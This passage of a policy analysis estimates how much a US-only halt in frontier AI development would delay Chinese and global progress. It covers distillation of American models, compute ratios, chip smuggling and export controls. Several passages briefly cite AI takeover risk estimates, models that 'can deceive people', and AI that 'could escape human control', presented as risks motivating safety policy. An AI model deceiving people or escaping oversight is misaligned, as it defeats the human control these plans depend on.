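### How much distillation contributes

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that distillation is common. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, where companies have software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material.

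In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly.

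The documents don't show how good the best Chinese models would be without distillation, and the examples that Reuters describes in detail involve fairly small models or narrow skills. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned in their paper that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, a weakness that a halt would expose.

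SCSP's report describes distillation on a much larger scale. It collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The report also describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day. If distillers value new models that much, they would notice a halt long before their own models had caught up.

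Anthropic's figures come from a competitor, cover only Claude, and are lower bounds for different periods. They also match the companies' results poorly. Moonshot made the best Chinese model of the summer with about an eighth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, though Moonshot may also have distilled other models or had exchanges that Anthropic didn't detect. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineering produced real gains and that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effect of distillation.

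Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and tried to estimate whether distillation saves enough compute to make up for that gap. The savings can be very large on single tests. On a science benchmark, versions of Qwen trained on the answers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched models that had used several times as much compute, and on a mathematics benchmark they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much.

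Distillation appears to save less across a broader range of abilities. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

Chinese developers can probably get enough data from American models to distil them. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. The size of the model being trained matters more than the amount of data. On a mathematics contest where R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems, a distilled model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind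 and worse on others.

Epoch's guess provides a rough check on the 80 percent dependence that Gan derived for a six-month lag. If distillation is worth five times the compute, Gan's link between compute and research speed implies that it would make the follower about 2.2 times as fast, which would account for about 55 percent of the follower's progress. Copied algorithms, espionage and other transfers would have to supply the remaining 25 percentage points. The comparison is crude, because Epoch's figure concerns the cost of reaching a given capability and Gan's concerns a whole country's research, but it suggests that 80 percent is rather high unless those other transfers are large.

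### Home-grown research

Distillation may matter less than US policymakers believe. Epoch cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that a model typically needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well, and that copied answers cannot fully replace this. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy American methods.

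Some Chinese methods are original, and DeepSeek published two of the best known. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model has to keep in memory about the text it has already read, so long texts take less memory to process. Group relative policy optimization trains a model by trial and error. The model answers the same question several times and learns from how the answers compare, which removes the need for a second model to judge each attempt. American companies are free to use these methods. In July 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

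Chinese developers would keep making progress if American developers stopped, but it is less clear that they could lead at close to the previous pace. Epoch points out that modern language models, the laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. It expects companies with more compute to keep finding new methods at least as fast as those with less, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute.

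scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could catching up being easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which direction works. So even if distillation has become unimportant, we should still expect Chinese progress to slow after a halt.

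The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyberattacks. American companies' safeguards block many requests for working attacks, so there would be few good answers to copy. But this wouldn't explain why K3 was also far behind in advanced mathematics, which the safeguards don't block.

A better test may already be under way. 祁 writes that American companies are now trying to limit how far their capabilities spread, which forces Chinese developers to rely more on their own models, compute, data and training methods. If Chinese progress slows as American companies tighten access, that would be the most direct evidence of dependence available without a halt. The late-2026 rankings fit this, but 祁 offers another explanation, that American companies' AI increasingly helps to build its successors. In that case American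 progress has sped up, and Chinese progress may not have slowed. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because it is fixable. If American companies stopped it before a halt, Chinese developers would start from further behind and have less help catching up.

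## What China could do with its own computing power

To go beyond the level where American developers stopped, Chinese developers would have to invent new methods, which takes far more compute than copying them. A developer that copies a method already knows that it works, so a few tests and one large training run may be enough. Finding a new method means testing many ideas on small models, and most of the ideas fail. The developer then tests the promising ones on larger models before starting a full training run, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

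The AI models that help with this research run on the same chips as the experiments, so a company that adds automated researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas. Larsen and Dean give an example of how a frontier company might divide its compute, with 64 percent going to making models more capable and only 19 percent to serving customers. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a country with less compute can try fewer approaches, support fewer leading companies and offer AI to fewer people.

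### How much compute each country has

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, counting all uses. In November 2026, the China analyst Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, expects a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027 unless Washington enforces its export controls much more strictly. Its forecast, published in December in *Recursive Self-Denial*, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

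Rented chips may explain much of the difference. Chinese companies can use American chips in foreign data centres over the internet. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that this could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute. If the 9 to 1 ratio excludes rented chips, including them would lower it to about 5.6 to 1.

The American lead was somewhat smaller a few years ago. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the 2024 shares of the world's AI compute at 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 10 percent for everyone else, a US-to-China ratio of 5 to 1. RAND's US and Chinese shares for May 2025 were 77 and 12 percent, or about 6.4 to 1. Anthropic projected about 11 to 1 in May 2026, but that figure depends on tighter export controls.

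Two ChinaTalk articles, both titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, independently estimate that China has computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and analysts use it as a unit of compute. One article adds up the supply of chips, and the other works back from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

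### From compute to research speed

No single company has all of a country's chips, so Parrack also compares companies. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates from this that its research is 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and because they usually learn less from the hundredth simultaneous experiment than from the first.

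If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power *p*, Parrack's two numbers determine *p*:

*p* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

A power of 0.5 is a square root, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. Gan's model uses the same relation.

At 1/1.9, or about 0.53, of the frontier's old speed, the Chinese company would need almost 23 months for progress that the American company would have made in 12. In the earlier example, where the leader stopped 24 months short of a milestone, the follower would take 8 months to catch up and about 45 more to reach the milestone, so the halt would delay it by about 29 months if the leader never restarted.

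Parrack uses the 1.9 to argue that the United States could pace its AI development and stay ahead, because American companies could use only twice as much compute for research as China and still extend their lead. The number was not calculated for a halt, but it can also describe one, since that too requires comparing how quickly two developers with equally good AI would make the same progress.

The table shows how the follower's speed beyond the halted level (*b* in the earlier formulas) changes with the power and the compute ratio. The power of 0.5 is a rough estimate, and 0.3 and 0.7 are there only for comparison.

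| Leader's compute ÷ follower's compute | *b* if *p* = 0.3 | *b* if *p* = 0.5 | *b* if *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 3.5 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The bottom row would apply if each country's AI companies shared all their discoveries and worked as one. American companies don't do that, but they do learn from each other, so the pace of frontier AI progress depends on more than one company's compute. A ratio of 3.5 therefore probably understates China's disadvantage.

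A compute advantage should matter more as AI takes over research. China can now make up for some of its missing chips with its many engineers. If AI models did nearly all the work, chips would determine how many researchers a developer had as well as how many experiments it could run, so Parrack expects more compute to increasingly mean faster progress. Compute would also matter more if some methods worked only at very large scale, because a developer that lacked the compute for a large enough run would never discover them.

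*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that Chinese developers can innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips because most of them publish their models' code and weights. When one Chinese company publishes a result, the others don't have to repeat the experiments behind it. By March 2026 outside developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, though that number measures popularity better than invention. Chinese companies also did their work near the frontier while they could still learn from American models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, found no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or in Kimi K2 that Chinese developers get more out of a given amount of compute.

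A Chinese company could also use more of its compute for research. If the ratio of 3.5 refers to total compute, and the American company uses 64 percent of its compute for research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, a Chinese company that used 85 percent would reduce the ratio in research compute to 2.6. That would raise *b* from 0.53 to 0.62.

All of these figures use today's compute, but as in Gan's model, the follower might own many more chips by the time it passed the halted level. If its compute had doubled by then, the ratio would be 1.75 instead of 3.5, and *b* would be 0.76. The delay therefore depends heavily on how fast China could add compute after a halt.

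### Where Chinese compute comes from

Most of China's AI compute has come from Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimate in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year. Of the 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 that Blablová and Rahman examined, more than 90 percent were trained on Western chips.

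Legal imports in 2026 depend on American licences for the H200, a stronger chip than the ones Nvidia designed for China. The Chinese government also limits these imports because it prefers that companies buy Chinese chips. A change in licensing could greatly affect how much compute China gains. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. It estimated that the ratio would fall below 4 if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a less powerful version of its newest chips.

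Smuggling is also a large source of China's computing power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That would be more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for the whole country.

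Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first and China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight.

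Huawei's entire output in 2026 may equal only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, recent Nvidia chips with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites this figure from the Institute for Progress, which also estimates American production at 6.89 million B300 equivalents. Smugglers may have brought more compute into China in 2026 than Huawei made. Even at the top of the range, Huawei's output would add only about 14 percent to the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that China already has. If output stayed at that level, doubling China's total would take about seven years.

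Other estimates of Huawei's output are higher, but most still put it far behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it describes as very aggressive. Huawei would still produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and, because Nvidia's output is growing faster, 2 percent in 2027.

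SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic forecast for China. It projects that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, will process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend AI processors, it could yield tens of millions of them a year. But SMIC also makes Huawei's phone chips, and AI processors are of little use without fast memory. Epoch AI concludes that even if Huawei keeps to its plans and Chinese memory makers meet their targets, China will not close the gap this decade.

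Chinese chips are also harder to make and use. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC on the same generation of technology, and that developers complain that Huawei's software crashes often. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run their models for users on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

### What a US-only halt would do to the supply

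An American halt would affect China's sources of computing power other than Huawei. American developers would no longer need chips to build better models, so those chips would become available to other buyers or for other uses. The halt would not directly affect Huawei's production.

Other buyers would probably take the chips that developers covered by a halt no longer wanted, at least at first. According to the Institute for Progress, about 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the main inputs for making chips were so scarce in 2026 that some customers offered twice the normal price. Chips made for China therefore took capacity away from American customers. A halt would ease that competition, and companies that serve users in America or elsewhere could buy the spare chips. If there were still too many, prices would fall and manufacturers would eventually make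 fewer.

If American developers stopped buying a fifth of the 6.89 million B300 equivalents expected for 2026, that would free about 1.4 million, or 3.5 million H100 equivalents, which is more than China's entire stock of AI chips. If a tenth of the freed chips reached China, they would add nearly as much compute as Huawei would produce that year under the most optimistic estimate.

The US could keep its export controls during a halt, since the two policies are separate. It tightened the controls in November, when the Commerce Department bureau that administers them announced a rule on remote access to American chips (BIS 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply data centres anywhere that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. They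 also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the US.

The rule had effects within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators there with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China. A halt would prevent them from training new frontier models this way, because it would apply to every data centre in the United States.

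Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States stopped smuggling, controlled remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, it would have 12 times as much compute as China in 2027 instead of 6 times. About half of the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise have that year therefore comes through channels that Washington could try to close. Under the square-root relation, losing that half would slow Chinese research by 29 percent. In the example, the 24 months of progress beyond the halted level would then take more than five years instead of just under four.

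Rhodium also considers a deal under which Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. This would cut the American lead in computing power to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes itself. With strict enforcement, the lead in 2030 would be 17 to 1 if Chinese production stays weak and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. Chinese research would be about 2.4 times faster with a 3 to 1 American lead than with a 17 to 1 lead.

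A halt would create pressure both to loosen and to tighten export controls on chips. Nvidia would want to replace lost domestic sales with sales abroad, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, already argues that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance. But Anthropic and its allies say the United States can slow its own development only if China slows too, so a government that ordered a halt would have a strong reason to tighten the controls. Rhodium expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between strict enforcement and a deal, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. The controls would probably remain formally in place during a halt, but good enforcement seems less likely given past smuggling, particularly with more chips for sale.

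### A single national project

The Chinese government could respond to a halt by giving one developer a large share of the country's chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that how many chips one developer can get matters more than the national total, because China needs only one developer that can keep up. It estimates China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and could possibly keep pace as runs grew to 300,000 or 500,000. By 2030, however, a single frontier model might need millions.

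Pooling could remove most of the delay that comes from China's shortage of compute. If China's leading developer has a fifth of the country's AI compute and a national project gathers half, the project would have 2.5 times as much as the developer had before. The American company's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to 1.4 times. Under the square-root relation, China's speed beyond the halted level would rise from 0.53 to 0.85 of the frontier's old speed, so the last 24 months of progress in the example would take 28 months instead of 45. The leading developer's real share could be higher or lower than a fifth.

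The usual reply is that most Chinese chips are already serving users. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate supports this, at least for the chips in active use. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies need at least about 558,000 H100 equivalents for their work, including about 430,000 to serve users and 128,000 for training and research. A project that took half of the total would have to take many chips away from paying customers.

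But the same estimate suggests that China has a lot of spare capacity. It scales 558,000 up to 2.8 million by assuming that Chinese companies use only 20 percent of their capacity, while the other chips are in reserve, in transit, between tasks or not yet fully online. The 20 percent figure is weak evidence because it comes from conversations and other people's guesses. If it is roughly right, a national project could grow considerably before users noticed.

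It would be difficult to use the spare chips together. Blablová and Rahman note that the chips belong to dozens of developers and that large groups of Huawei chips have performed poorly. In the training runs Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025, it used only several thousand chips at a time, while frontier training uses hundreds of thousands. A large training run needs chips that are close together and exchange data quickly. Small experiments and automated researchers don't need this as much, so a project could spread them over many sites and keep its best Nvidia chips for the large runs. It could free more of those Nvidia chips by moving users to Huawei chips.

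Pooling would also go against current Chinese policy. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Beijing's goal is to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors, rather than to build artificial general intelligence. Putting half of China's compute into research would leave only half for those uses. Parrack calculates that the United States could match that research effort and still have 17 times as much compute as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces. During an American halt, the United States would spend no compute on research, and the ratio would be 18 to 1. Beijing would have to weigh the chance to lead in AI against falling further behind in using it.

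## Estimates for a halt by the United States alone

In the most direct published estimate for a US-only halt, the AI Futures Project said in August 2026 that Chinese developers would need about a year to reach the level where American developers stopped. It concluded that domestic action could delay progress by "at most a year or so" unless China chose to regulate its own developers, whereas an international agreement could delay it by years and perhaps decades.

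### The published figures

Most other estimates for US action are for a slowdown, not a halt. Larsen and Dean estimate that if AI companies limited capability research to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027, this would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins once AI can improve itself with little human help, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up a more durable policy.

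Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans for handling AI that might turn against its developers by how much political support they need. Strong international cooperation would allow ten years for safety work, a plan led by the US government one to three years, and a leading company using up its own lead two to nine months. The government could secure more time than a company partly because the leading company's closest rivals are usually American too, and the government could stop them all at once. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent in the ten-year plan and 75 percent if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent it.

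| Author | Date | What is stopped or slowed | What the number measures | Result | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | All American work on more capable models | Catch-up time | About 12 months | China is 4 to 8 months behind and owes much of its progress to American models and algorithms |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | American development, by a halt or by pacing | Time gained | At most a year or so | China does not regulate its developers, and the US speeds up again if China is about to dominate |
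| Greenblatt | October 2025 | Development under a plan led by the US government | Lead time for safety work | 1 to 3 years | Washington has the political will |
| Greenblatt | October 2025 | Development at one leading company | Lead time for safety work | 2 to 9 months | The company is willing to use up its lead |
| Larsen and Dean | November 2026 | Capability research, limited to 15 percent of compute | Delay to the intelligence explosion | About 1 year | The limit applies from January 2027 |
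| Gan | November 2026 | All American development, for 12 months | Delay until AI surpasses human scientists in every field | About 5 months | Companies keep buying chips, and the US resumes at full speed |
| Lifland | December 2026 | Use of new models in AI research, for 60 to 90 days | Delay to full automation of AI research, and of nearly all white-collar work | 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months | The wait applies to every improvement from January 2027 |
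| Lifland | December 2026 | The same, for 14 days | The same | 2 weeks, and 4 weeks | The wait applies throughout the period when AI takes over AI research |
| Lifland | December 2026 | One large training run, for six weeks | Delay to dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | All other research continues |
| Gould and Bostock | 2026 | Use of new models in AI research, for 60 days | Delay to superintelligence | About 4 months | The wait applies to each new model |

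These figures are the judgements and model results of a few researchers, several of them at the AI Futures Project. None comes from a forecasting platform or a survey of experts, so the table doesn't show how widely people in the field share these views.

The one-year figure for a halt is a catch-up time, while the one-year figure for the 15 percent limit is how much later American developers, who would keep working, would reach the intelligence explosion. A rough calculation suggests that the figure for the limit is plausible if the intelligence explosion is close. If speed grows with the square root of compute, a company that cut capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 15 percent would work at about 48 percent of its old speed. It would reach a milestone that had been 11 months away about a year late, and the delay would be longer for later milestones.

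The limit delays the whole world by a year only if Chinese developers don't reach the same capabilities first. If they start six months behind, they would have to average about three quarters of the frontier's speed before the limit to arrive at the same time as the slowed American companies.

### The speed behind the one-year estimate

The AI Futures Project gives China's lag and the time it would take to catch up, but not how fast Chinese developers would progress during that time. If they cover four to eight months of progress in 12 months, they move at one third to two thirds of the frontier's old speed. China had been matching that speed, so the estimates imply that it would slow by between one third and two thirds.

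The lag and the speed are both uncertain, and varying them independently changes the catch-up time a lot. The table shows the catch-up time in months.

| Lag before the halt | One third of the old speed | Half | Two thirds | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 months | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 months | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

A one-year delay is near the middle of the table, but the project's ranges for lag and speed also allow for six months or two years. These extremes aren't especially unlikely, because a country with stronger research would tend to have a shorter lag before the halt and also keep more of its speed afterwards. The lag may also be longer than eight months. A participant in a discussion published as Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* put it at six to nine months, and closing a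 nine-month lag at half speed would take 18 months.

Greenblatt's one to three years is harder to reach with a halt alone. If Chinese developers start six months behind and take three years to catch up, they are moving at only one sixth of the frontier's old speed. The compute gap between leading companies suggests they would move at about half the frontier's old speed, even without help from American models. A delay near three years would therefore probably require measures that slow China directly, such as much tighter chip controls or better protection against theft.

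The AI Futures Project's "at most" estimate assumes that Washington restarts when China catches up. If Washington never restarted, the delay could be much longer. In one of the project's examples, AI progress at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost all intellectual work. Suppose that the halt begins when AI has just automated coding, that China takes a year to catch up, and that it then moves at 0.53 times the frontier's pre-halt speed, as the compute gap suggests. China would reach the second milestone 28 months later than the United States would have without a halt.

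The delay could also be shorter than the catch-up time. In Gan's model it is, because American companies accumulate chips. Another reason, which Parrack mentions, is that development at full speed also has setbacks. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If American companies would have lost three months to such setbacks anyway, and they used the halt to fix the causes, the halt would delay the milestone by three months less.

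### How much a year is worth

A separate dispute is whether a one-year delay would be worth having. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects researchers to learn a lot from them.

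Lifland, replying to Amodei's second essay on 1 December, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with other countries.

A year could still help, even if it isn't enough. In the AI Futures Project's example, careful regulation lowers the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative, and they apply to a rule that limits risk month by month and lets development continue when it is safe enough. A halt might do better or worse than this rule.

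The value of a year also depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project is confident that the United States should slow down sharply once AI can do all the coding in AI companies, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to slow down immediately. Slowing down early adds time mostly before AI can automate coding, rather than in the more dangerous period afterwards. It also risks using up the lead before it is most needed. But a government that waits may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones.

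### Whether China would slow down without American models

People often argue both that China would overtake the United States if American developers slowed down and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. *America First* points out that these claims seem to conflict. If Chinese developers mostly copy, a US-only halt might make a treaty unnecessary. The commentary suggests measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. If the share is large, unilateral action might be nearly as effective as global action, and much faster.

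*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) also rejects the idea that China would win if the United States paced its AI development, and argues that people who believe this misjudge Beijing's capabilities. The "missile gap" was the mistaken belief, held by many American politicians in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

China could depend heavily on American models and still overtake the United States. In Gan's scenario, the follower initially gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader and passes it after a year, but then moves at only half the leader's old speed. In that case, a halt would slow global AI progress a good deal, and China would take the lead unless the United States restarted.

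The participant in the Stanford discussion worried even about followers that stay behind, because a model six to nine months behind the frontier also becomes dangerous once the frontier is advanced enough. A halt would help, at least for a time, by stopping the frontier before the followers' models cross the next threshold.

A US-only halt could replace a treaty only if Chinese developers depended heavily on American ones. If they took one year to catch up and the United States never restarted, a five-year delay to a milestone 18 months away would require them to move at about 27 percent of the frontier's speed before the halt once they had caught up. With the square-root relation, this requires an American compute advantage of more than 13 to 1. Rhodium Group expects 12 to 1 in 2027 if Washington strictly enforces its chip controls, but that figure compares whole countries. The advantage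 of one leading American company over its Chinese counterpart is about 3.5 to 1, and China would acquire more chips during the five years. A delay of two to three years is easier to defend than a five-year delay, but even that depends on American developers staying stopped after China has passed them.

The argument in *America First* is also stronger for secrecy than for a halt. If American companies released fewer capabilities but kept improving their internal models, Chinese developers would have less to copy while the Americans moved further ahead. A halt would stop internal improvement too, so the American lead would start to shrink immediately, even if China slowed down.

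Chinese officials deny that their companies rely on American models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called this "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The denial is weak evidence about how much Chinese firms depend on American models, because Beijing would have reason to issue it whether or not they do.

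### Whether a halt would give China the lead

US officials have mostly viewed a halt as an advantage for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes both from Reuters reports. Neither official said how many months of delay it would take for the United States to lose its lead.

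In the September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects could pull ahead. He expects the Chinese projects to take AI safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and writes that even if nothing went wrong, those projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

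Amodei's limit is stricter than the AI Futures Project's estimate. It is right only if Chinese developers could advance as fast as the frontier did before the halt, without new American models. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own allegations of large-scale distillation.

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on how fast China would catch up. The second would also count against a worldwide halt. The third could change, since he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

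AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote on 6 December that the US industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He thought a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two. That is much less than the years or decades the AI Futures Project expects from an international agreement, and not much more than it expects from a halt by the United States alone.

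Amodei thinks the American lead could grow. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his argument that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act. But chip controls alone might not add much time. If Chinese developers could otherwise progress at the frontier's full speed, halving their compute would lengthen a six-month catch-up time to only about eight and a half months.

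Losing the lead for a while may also be less serious than US officials suggest. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, rather than a lead of a few months in research. If the United States resumed its old speed when China drew level, and China continued at 0.53 of that speed, American models would take about seven months to reach a level that Chinese developers would need another six months to match. Distillation and theft would slow the recovery, but even with equally good models the United States could run far more AI than China.

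Bauschard asks what a lead in AI means. One country might have the better model for mathematics while the other uses more AI in its factories, and a small advantage on benchmarks may disappear with the next release. A country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained people to turn a better model into military power. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei also warns that AI could escape human control, yet assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese government.

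These objections are weaker if AI takes over AI research. A lead of a few months could then grow quickly, because the country with the better AI would improve it faster. A close race would also leave both countries less time for safety work when they most needed it. A halt that used up the American lead shortly before that stage could increase the danger, even if American developers restarted in time to avoid falling behind.

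Lifland's proposal tries to get around this problem by using the halt to open negotiations and show Beijing that Washington is serious. The time for negotiations would be limited, though. If China is six months behind and moves at half the pre-halt speed, it catches up after 12 months. If Washington wanted to restart with a two-month lead, negotiators would have only eight months.

### How Beijing might respond

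China's response could affect the delay more than the uncertainty about how far behind it is. The next table continues the earlier example, in which China is six months behind and American developers at full speed would reach a milestone in 18 months. If China keeps its present policies, it moves at half the frontier's pre-halt speed until it catches up, and at 0.53 of that speed afterwards. In the racing case, the Chinese government pools enough compute to raise these speeds to 0.75 and 0.85. In the third case, China slows its development to half the speed it would otherwise have had. These speeds are illustrative.

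| Chinese response | Catch-up time | Delay if the US restarts when China catches up | Delay if the US never restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 8 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| Keeps its present policies | 12 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Slows to half speed | 24 months | 24 months | 74 months |

If China stopped completely, the delay would last as long as both countries kept their halts in place and no third country caught up.

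A US halt would give China reasons both to speed up and to slow down. It would offer China its first realistic chance to lead in AI, which might justify the cost of a national project. But it would also remove China's fear that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, so China might feel less need to hurry. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that this fear could lead China to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before it was too late.

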